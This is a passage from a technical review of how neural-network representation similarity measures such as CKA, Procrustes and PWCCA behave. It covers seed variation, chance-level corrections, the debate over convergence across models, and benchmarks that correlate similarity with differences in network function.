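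The results also depend on what the seed changes. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured CKA between the layers within each language model and found nearly the same pattern across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But the runs appear to have started from the same pretrained blocks, with only the input and output parts reinitialized, so they were probably much more similar than fully independent runs would be. The comparison also doesn't show that layers match across models, because two models could have the same pattern of similarity between their own layers even if no layer of one resembled any layer of the other.

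Fully independent runs can differ in behavior. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of small language models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed sets both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less so. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. A similarity score well below 1 between two seeds may therefore be correct, and it would be a mistake to treat the seed baseline as the score of two identical networks.

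Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and became outliers in accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the probabilities these models assign to text and found that both runs were much further from the other seeds than those were from one another. It left them out when calculating the typical distance between seeds. This is reasonable for describing ordinary variation, but it lowers the typical distance and so makes every other difference look larger by comparison. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used seeds 1 to 5 of the same model and found that one never learned to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Instability may be the cause, since those five include both unstable runs. Even so, a measure that rated this network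 the same as the others at every layer would miss a real difference in function.

### Layer correspondence in language models

The *PolyPythias* runs are well suited to the layer-matching test, but van der Wal and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the runs' representations to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech. They found similar results across seeds. Each classifier used a learned mixture of all the layers, so this similarity provides little evidence about whether layer 5 in one run corresponds to layer 5 in another.

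In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared corresponding points inside nine Pythia models of 70 million parameters. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, on one seed and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second seed's activations worse than predicting their average would. After one Procrustes rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance, almost as much as on the seed it was trained on. This is good evidence that a measure for comparing seeds should ignore rotation. It doesn't show that corresponding layers match best, because comparing each point with its counterpart doesn't rule out another layer fitting just as well.

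Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) ran the matching test on language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Their method builds a dictionary for each layer from the model's own activations, adding an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. Each entry is labelled with the text and word fragment it came from, so two layers can be compared by the share of labels they have in common. This measure matched layers better than CKA and SVCCA did. The set of inputs that are hard to reconstruct evidently carries information about a layer's depth, though the result doesn't show whether it carries much else.

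The broadest evidence comes from models that differ in much more than their seed. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models from five companies and institutes, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts, found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer, and computed the overlap for every pair of layers in every pair of models. Layers at similar relative depths shared the most neighbours. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

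The test for this pattern compared the average overlap in a band around the diagonal of each table of layers with the average outside it. The band had the higher average for all 276 pairs of models, and the largest *p*-value was 0.005 after allowance for the dependence between nearby layers. Passing this test is easier than picking the right layer every time. The band also widens with the difference in depth between the models. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, it pairs each Mistral layer with 49 Llama layers. Later layers also tended to resemble one another, which blurred the diagonal. The evidence supports a shared progression through the network better than a strict pairing of layers.

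The similarity between models at a given depth may be quite superficial. Many of the seven texts that Llama and Gemma agreed on ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. How well corresponding layers match also depends on the inputs. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. On web text, corresponding layers matched at every depth, but on prompts designed to test instruction-following, the later layers were much less similar.

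## How high would a score be by chance?

Two matrices of independent random numbers have a linear CKA of about 0.5 if each has as many columns as rows, so a score that seems to show moderate similarity can arise by chance. The layer test only ranks scores, but interpreting how high a score is requires knowing what unrelated representations would score with the same number of inputs and neurons.

### Why unrelated representations score above zero

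Suppose *X* and *Y* each contain *n* rows and *d* columns of independent draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Subtracting the column means leaves each column with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The matrix *Y*ᵀ*X* has *d*² entries, each with an expected square of *n* − 1, and the expected value of ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² is (*n* − 1)*d*(*n* + *d*). Putting these averages into the formula for linear CKA gives

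$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The score expected by chance is 0.09 when the width is a tenth of the number of inputs, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.89 when the width is eight times the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an older approximation that simplifies to *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1) for equal widths, which is practically the same.

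The excess comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. An input's inner product with itself is always positive, here about *d*, while its inner products with other inputs are randomly positive or negative and typically about √*d* in size. The diagonals therefore match even when the other entries don't. The diagonal's share of each table's sum of squared entries is *nd*²/(*nd*² + *n*²*d*), which is again *d*/(*n* + *d*).

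Real activations are not independent random numbers, and a few directions usually hold most of their variance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of pairing one network's inputs with the other's at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

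*D* is the effective dimension, calculated from the variances λ along a representation's directions. Representation A in the earlier example has 51 directions, but half its variance is in one of them, so its effective dimension is 3.9. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations like A have an average CKA of 0.004, whereas the formula for independent numbers gives 0.05. A chance level calculated from a layer's width can therefore be much too high.

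The score is also inflated when the representations are related. Suppose each column of *Y* has correlation ρ with the matching column of *X* and is unrelated to the others. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be ρ², but the calculation above gives (*n*ρ² + *d*)/(*n* + *d*). A true value of 0.25 becomes 0.63 when *d* equals *n*. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for a fixed number of inputs the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

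Other measures have different chance levels. In nearest-neighbour overlap, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being one of that input's *k* neighbours in the other. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, this is about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers. RSA stayed near zero when Gröger and colleagues ran it on random numbers, as expected for a correlation that leaves out the diagonal. PWCCA approached its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs. These differences make it risky to compare raw scores across measures, or across layers of different widths.

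### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network should resemble which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated representations, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log(L_A L_B)}$$

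where *L* is the number of layers in each network, μ and σ describe the average chance score and how much it varies, and *C* is a constant. The bound grows slowly with depth, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real networks offer fewer independent chances than the count suggests.

With 1,024 inputs, luck in the search should matter very little. A formula in Shi and colleagues gives the version of CKA that corrects for the diagonal a standard deviation of about 0.0014 over random pairings. If its scores were roughly normal, the best of a thousand independent tries would be less than 0.005 above the average. For uncorrected CKA, differences in chance level between layers are a larger problem. A deeper network offers more layers to choose from, and the search favours those with a high effective dimension, which score high even without any relationship.

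### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the representations being compared. They keep *X* fixed and shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that *X*'s activations for one image, for example, are paired with *Y*'s activations for another. Each representation keeps its width, variances and internal geometry, and only the matching of inputs between the two is lost.

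The procedure starts with the real score, *s*, and the scores from *K* random shuffles. Sorting all *K* + 1 scores gives a threshold τ, below which about 95% of them lie. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order. The *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}$$

so 200 shuffles can't give a *p*-value below about 0.005. The corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

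where *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. For instance, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, as does a raw score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90.

In the example with correlated columns, subtracting the average chance score and then dividing by one minus that average gives exactly ρ², the score that unlimited inputs would give. This is a good reason to rescale and not just subtract. The correction uses the threshold, which is slightly higher than the average, so the corrected score is slightly lower than ρ².

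When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the correction has to repeat the search for that maximum. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps the highest. Reordering each layer separately would break the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the threshold would no longer match the search that produced the reported score. Correcting each pair first and then taking the maximum is not enough. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues with unrelated layers, scores corrected that way still rose with depth, while repeating the whole search removed the rise.

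The method works for any measure and needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed, but it does assume that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffles have to keep each group together, or the threshold may be too low.

### Are large models converging?

The correction matters most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim about large models that Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models.

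Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, making 204 pairs. Every pair processed the same 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, and the score was the maximum over layers. The ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so differences in chance level could have been large. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity score:

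| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models didn't seem to agree on how close the neighbours are, because a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs gave scores indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models.

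The result is clear for neighbours but less clear for global geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero. Width is also a hard way to explain the fall in debiased CKA, because debiased CKA already has an average chance score of zero at every layer.

### Replies to the re-analysis

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. They found that the threshold for a maximum over layers follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. In an invented example, one pair of layers scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.35 with a chance level of 0.30. The maximum is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.30, so the corrected score is 0.14, whereas correcting the first pair alone would give 0.33. If larger models have layers with higher effective dimensions, the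 correction lowers their scores more, even when their best-matching layers have low chance levels.

They tested this on four families of language models. Correcting the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, because the raw score grew faster with size than the threshold did. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

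That is a fair conclusion, though their results also show that these trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends can also depend on preprocessing, even the nearest-neighbour trend, which holds up under shuffling. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each input's activations to unit length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

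*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes that convergence is only local. For each model, it connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. When the shared links also had to agree in length, the rise with model size flattened as this requirement became stricter. The same happened with shared neighbours.

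However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so comparing trees largely repeats the neighbour test. The models usually shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but with no established trend with size. There is therefore little evidence of convergence in the tree's global structure.

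Neighbour overlap can be many times higher than chance even when two models agree on very few neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 original images and captions as queries but searched for their ten nearest neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance, although with 15 million candidates the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

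Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, and that the overlap stays fairly stable if *k* grows with the collection. But a finer test doesn't always lower the score. When they increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384, overlap between Pythia models from different seeds hardly changed, while the median for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories much more than on details within them. The similarity that remains above the shuffled baseline is better described as shared coarse structure than as a shared representation.

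### Correcting the formula instead

Debiased CKA is an alternative to shuffling that needs only one calculation. It sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and adjusts the remaining terms so that the average score over random pairings is exactly zero. Individual scores can be slightly negative. Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matched their shuffled correction on simulated data.

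Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, according to the approximation they quote. Debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. For magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, uncorrected CKA was equally high whether or not the recordings were matched to the right photographs, and debiased CKA showed no similarity. For functional MRI, debiased CKA showed a small positive similarity that disappeared when the matching was shuffled.

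Brain recordings have another source of error, because they capture only a few of the neurons. Kang and colleagues show that this lowers CKA and CCA, since the main directions of a small sample of neurons are a blurred version of those of the whole population. This is consistent with the inflation described above, which comes from having too few inputs for the width, because Kang and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and ask what the missing neurons would have added. Their remedy estimates the blurring and reverses part of it, assuming that the variances of the population's directions follow a power law, but it can recover only the strongest directions.

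No correction can make CKA exactly right on average when both inputs and neurons are samples from something larger. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator in that setting. They recommend the squared distance between the two centred tables of inner products, which does have one. For *M* inputs and *N*₁ and *N*₂ neurons, its variance is at most proportional to

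$$\Delta^2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}$$

where Δ is the true distance. If one network contributes only 50 neurons, ε can't fall below 0.02 however many inputs the researchers add. The disadvantage of this distance is that it depends on the overall scale of the activations, which CKA ignores. In a comparison of two complete artificial networks there are no missing neurons, so debiased CKA with plenty of inputs is usually good enough.

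### Similarity that comes from the inputs

A shuffled baseline doesn't correct for similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, so even networks that have learned nothing may represent them similarly. Shuffling breaks this agreement between the networks, so the unshuffled score looks high by comparison.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that the tables used in RSA and CKA correlate strongly with the similarities between the raw inputs, especially in shallow layers. They used regression to remove the input similarities from each network's table and compared what was left, which helped to distinguish networks with similar functions from random ones. But if two networks have both learned to preserve the same property of the input, this correction hides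 something they really share.

In a related control, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random numbers into two unrelated random networks, and the corrected CKA was zero. But random numbers have little of the similarity structure that photographs have, so photographs might give a different result.

Comparing untrained copies of the networks, the control suggested for the layer test, is more direct here too, because any similarity the trained networks have beyond that of their untrained copies must come from training. The seed baseline then shows how much extra similarity to expect.

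A score far above the shuffled baseline shows only that the two networks treat these inputs similarly in some way. In the re-analysis, all 204 pairs scored above the baseline on both CKA and neighbour overlap. With 1,024 inputs, a debiased CKA of 0.005 between two fixed layers would normally be enough to do so. The network that recognises animals and the one that reads a mark in the corner would probably score above it too, since both may group the photographs by label. A proposed match between the parts of two networks supports a claim about mechanism only if it scores higher than incorrect matches as well as shuffled inputs.

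## Does a measure react to changes that alter function and ignore those that do not?

A measure can match layers across seeds well above chance and still give a badly damaged network almost the same score as an intact one. Ding and colleagues designed their experiments to catch this kind of failure. They treat a similarity measure as a test that sorts pairs of representations into "essentially similar" and "importantly different", and judge it by two properties from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect. It needs both properties, because a measure that rates every pair as identical has perfect specificity but no sensitivity.

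### Two simple tests on BERT

The first experiments used BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. The inputs came from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second.

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues assumed that two networks differing only in seed are alike, because such networks make highly correlated predictions on familiar kinds of input. They took five pairs of BERT models with different seeds and compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. Unlike the layer test, this comparison shows how large a seed difference is relative to the distances between layers within one network.

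Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other, which was trained from a different seed, than from any layer of its own network. Changing the seed therefore increased the distance more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 4 and 7, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Procrustes performed between PWCCA and CKA, and depth had a larger effect than the seed only for layers four or five apart.

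To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components (its directions of variation, ranked by variance), starting with the one with the least variance. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once the damaged copy was further from the original than two networks trained from different random seeds typically are from each other under the same measure. In the last layer, the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion; guessing would give 50%.

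| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the removal of components until only about 23 of the 768 were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The order of the three measures follows largely from how they weight directions. Unlike Procrustes, CKA squares each direction's variance. PWCCA weights each direction roughly by its standard deviation, so low-variance directions count for more. Representation B in the earlier example is what remains of A after this kind of deletion.

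The detection threshold for each measure also depends on how far apart it places two seeds, so the test does not isolate sensitivity. PWCCA places different seeds far apart, which gives it a high threshold and makes its early detection more impressive. The test also measures damage on only one task, and components that a film-review probe does not need might be essential for another task.

### Replacing intuition with a correlation

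Both tests rest on a guess about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues replaced the guess with a measured quantity, *f*, such as a probe's accuracy or the accuracy of the whole network on unusual inputs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set *S* of representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, *A*.
3. For every representation *B* in the set, compute its distance from the reference, *d*(*A*, *B*), and the difference in function, |*f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*)|.
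4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

A Spearman correlation (ρ) of 1 means that ranking the representations by their distance from the reference gives the same order as ranking them by how much their accuracy differs from the reference's. A correlation of 0 means that the difference in accuracy does not tend to rise or fall with distance.

The reference is the most accurate representation because two poor networks may make quite different mistakes, so a poor reference could be further from another poor network than from a good one. Even a perfect measure should score well below 1, since it has to respond to every important difference and *f* captures only one. Ding and colleagues therefore look for consistently high correlations across many choices of *f*.

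Ding and colleagues argue that similarity measures are useful even when *f* is available. In their view, defining the distance between two networks as the difference in their accuracy on a few probes can miss differences that matter, while a measure based on the representations themselves can point to behaviour that nobody thought to test.

### The four benchmarks

The first benchmark varies seed and depth. It has 120 representations from ten BERT models, and *f* comes from two probes, one for the film-review task (SST-2) and one for deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). An image version uses 70 representations from five ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with probes for a 100-class version of CIFAR-10 and for house numbers (SVHN).

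The second benchmark varies the random seed and the number of deleted components. Ten BERT models at 14 levels of deletion give 140 representations for each of the last five layers.

In the third, all 100 BERT models start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the seed for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to MNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen released these models after finding that they performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but very differently on part of a dataset called HANS, where each example's two sentences share words but the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on that part ranges from 0 to nearly 60% and serves as *f*.

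The fourth benchmark, a challenge set, uses the accuracy of 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds, on "stress tests" involving antonyms and numbers. Its image version uses 100 ResNet-14 networks and corrupts the photographs in 19 ways, such as blurring them or changing their contrast. In the third and fourth benchmarks, the representations come from ordinary inputs, so a measure has to predict behaviour on inputs that are not represented in either matrix.

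| Benchmark | Function | Size | Procrustes (ρ) | CKA (ρ) | PWCCA (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seed and depth | Probe: QNLI | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| 1. Seed and depth | Probe: SST-2 | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 1. Seed and depth, images | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 70 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| 1. Seed and depth, images | Probe: SVHN | 70 | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| 2. Seed and deletion | Probe: SST-2 | 140 × 5 layers | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
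| 3. Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 100 × 12 layers | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| 4. Both seeds | Antonym stress test | 100 × 8 layers | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| 4. Both seeds | Numerical stress test | 100 × 8 layers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| 4. Seed, images | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1,900 × 14 layers | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for images because those layers have more neurons than there are inputs.

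CKA does best when depth varies and worst when components are missing, and PWCCA does the reverse, as the simple tests suggested. Procrustes consistently ranks first or second of the three in every language row, though its average there, 0.58, is only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. Ding and colleagues attribute this consistency to its weighting of small directions, which falls between those of CCA and CKA.

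None of the measures did well on the challenge set. On the numerical stress test, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12 and were not statistically significant at most layers. The image average of 0.06 combines positive and negative correlations. For Procrustes, the correlation was 0.17 for one kind of noise and −0.23 for changed contrast. Under changed contrast, the networks that Procrustes placed further from the most accurate network tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

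Ding and colleagues suggest that the challenge set may be harder because accuracy varies less than it does on HANS, or because two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. The first explanation doesn't fit the image results very well, because accuracy on photographs with changed contrast varied by about 25 percentage points across seeds.

### Some seed differences matter

Ding and colleagues' first simple test counted any response to a change of seed as a fault, an assumption they revised after seeing the results on HANS. The fine-tuning seed alone can determine whether a BERT model gets none of the HANS sentences right or more than half of them. A measure that rated all 100 models as identical would pass the simple test but miss this difference. The correlation procedure instead gives a measure a higher score when its response to seeds follows differences in accuracy.

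PWCCA, which failed the simple test, has the highest correlation of the three measures on HANS. Plain CCA does slightly better, averaging 0.58 across the 12 layers. This probably has something to do with the models sharing one pretrained network. Their small directions don't differ because of separate pretraining, so differences there are more likely to reflect fine-tuning. In the first benchmark, where each model has its own pretraining seed, the same sensitivity to small directions puts PWCCA last.

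The averages hide large differences between layers, especially for CKA. At layer 7, CKA had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy on HANS, slightly above both Procrustes and PWCCA. By the last layer, CKA's correlation had fallen to 0.19, while PWCCA's was still 0.57. Someone who tested only the middle of the network would have no reason to prefer Procrustes to CKA.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

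The choice of reference matters because the procedure compares every representation with just one other. 100 networks form 4,950 pairs, and a single reference uses 99 of them. If that network is unusual, it affects all 99 distances.

To check their ranking on HANS, Ding and colleagues drew 100 models at random with replacement 2,000 times, choosing a new reference each time. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, which did significantly better than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant. This check only partly tests the effect of the choice of reference, because each draw has about a 63% chance of including the most accurate model. The ReSi benchmark avoids choosing a reference by correlating distance with difference in function across all pairs of networks.

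The correlations also depend on which representations are in the set. Probe accuracy changes strongly with depth in BERT, so a measure that only counted the layers between two representations would probably do well on the first benchmark. A good measure needs high correlations on that benchmark, but they are weak evidence that it would detect a difference between two networks at the same depth. The third and fourth benchmarks test this harder case, and the correlations there are much lower.

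The correlation can change considerably with the set of networks tested. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui and colleagues repeated the corrupted-image benchmark on 50 ResNet-18 networks. CKA's average correlation was 0.139, which is very weak but more than twice its average for ResNet-14. Correcting CKA for similarities between the raw images raised the average only to 0.145.

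The correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs was hardly better, at 0.163, so unusual inputs are not the only difficulty. These networks' accuracies on ordinary photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points around 89%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation on 10,000 test images, so there may have been almost no real differences in accuracy for a measure to detect.

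Testing a measure against a single functional quantity can also penalise it for detecting a real difference in function. Suppose two networks are each 80% accurate but never make a mistake on the same input. Exactly one of them is correct on 40% of the inputs, yet their accuracies are equal, so a measure that places them far apart is scored down. Probe accuracy has a further weakness, because the network's output may not depend on the information that a probe can extract from a layer.

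The last problem is that many of the representations are related. The 120 in the first benchmark come from only ten training runs, and the 100 models in the language challenge set share ten pretraining seeds. Ordinary *p*-values are valid only for independent observations, so they exaggerate the evidence here. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their test of the differences between measures to HANS, where the models have separate fine-tuning seeds. The total of 30,480 comparisons is also less impressive than it looks, since 26,600 of them reuse the same 1,400 image representations for 19 kinds of corruption.

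Some of these conclusions are therefore better supported than others. CKA's weak response to small components follows from its formula, and the experiments show that these components can matter for a probe. No valid significance test supports CKA's small lead over Procrustes on depth (0.905 against 0.890) or Procrustes' overall lead on the language tasks.

### Later measures on the same tests

Later studies have mostly repeated the basic pattern. *ContraSim* (2023) compared measures on matching layers, which tests only specificity. CKA scored 72% against PWCCA's 38% on one language dataset, and 78% against 47% on CIFAR-10. The paper's own measure, which first passes the representations through a trained encoder, matched every layer correctly when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It also beat the other measures when the datasets differed.

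The same caution applies to *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), which repeated both simple tests on image classifiers. Its specificity test compared two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. The new measure scored corresponding layers as more similar than CKA did, particularly late in the network. Given the results on HANS, a higher score between seeds is not clearly better. CKA may have been responding to a real difference between the two networks, and one pair is too few to tell.

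*GULP* (2022) proposes a measure that can be adjusted between the two extremes. It defines the distance between two representations as the largest possible disagreement between their ridge regression predictions, over all quantities one might predict. When λ, the regression's penalty on large weights, is zero, the measure is a form of CCA, and when λ is large, it behaves more like CKA.

Rerunning three of the language benchmarks showed that no single value of GULP's λ was best. A large λ gave the highest correlations when depth varied, ahead of CKA. On HANS, this time with 50 models, a small λ did best, alongside CCA, PWCCA and Procrustes. CKA and PWCCA differ in the same way, and a researcher would have to know which kind of difference mattered before choosing λ. On the stress tests, all the correlations were again weak. Only versions of GULP with λ above 0.01 reached statistical significance,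 and the shared pretraining seeds make that significance doubtful.

The clearest improvement on the challenge set comes from AD-CKA, a measure introduced in *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026). AD-CKA compares whole networks instead of single layers. For each layer, it turns the table of similarities between inputs into probabilities of stepping from one input to another. It then multiplies the tables for all the layers, which gives the probabilities for a walk through the inputs that takes one step per layer. Finally, it applies CKA to the resulting tables for the two networks. The multiplication is meant to preserve relationships between inputs that appear throughout a network and weaken those specific to single layers.

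| Measure | Antonym stress test (ρ) | Numerical stress test (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CKA, all eight layers combined | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Best older measure, averaged over layers | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Best older measure at its best layer | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The comparison with the averages favours AD-CKA, which combines eight layers before computing one correlation. The older measures' figures are averages of eight separate correlations, so layers with weak correlations lower them. The last row of the table favours the older measures, because it picks the best layer after seeing the results. AD-CKA beats even that figure for antonyms, but ordinary CKA at layer 6 does better on the numerical test. With 100 models, a weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.1 even if the models are independent, so the numerical result could easily be due to chance. A fairer comparison would average an older measure's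 distances over all eight layers before computing its correlation.

AD-CKA's success doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. When Khandait and Gerken ran it on BERT models from ReSi, its correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.43 for film reviews but −0.09 for MNLI. They also made a separate choice of which layers to combine for each test and architecture, which may have inflated the better results. Procrustes isn't consistently the best measure either. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues compared the results of Ding and colleagues with later and larger comparisons, including ReSi, and found that no measure stands out across them.

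## Does a measure track what the network uses or only what can be decoded?

Probe accuracy shows what information a layer contains, but the rest of the network may not use all of it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. The first responds to whether a photograph shows an animal, and the second to whether the scene is indoors. The next layer gives the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A probe on this layer can decode perfectly whether a scene is indoors, but that information has no effect on the network's output.

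If we silence the second neuron, the probe for indoor scenes falls to chance accuracy, but the network's output doesn't change. If we silence the first, the network can no longer recognise animals. In both cases, linear CKA between the original layer and the damaged one is 0.71, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.59. The measures can't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one because they don't use the next layer's weights.

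### Information that networks carry but don't need

Real networks also contain decodable information that they can lose without much harm. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (*Much Easier Said Than Done*, 2022) studied four convolutional networks trained to classify photographs: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each image class and layer, they calculated each unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to that class than to others, and its average activity over all images. They used these two numbers to sort each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size.

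They then trained a probe to identify the class from each group's units alone. Separately, they set those units' outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

The probes did best on units with a strong preference for or against the class. This makes sense, since a unit that is reliably inactive for one kind of bird identifies that bird as well as a unit that responds to it. But only a small share of the selective units mattered to the network. Removing the group of units that was both most selective for the class and most active usually did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, zeroing that group lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places in the ranking. The contrast was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where removing other groups could also do considerable damage.

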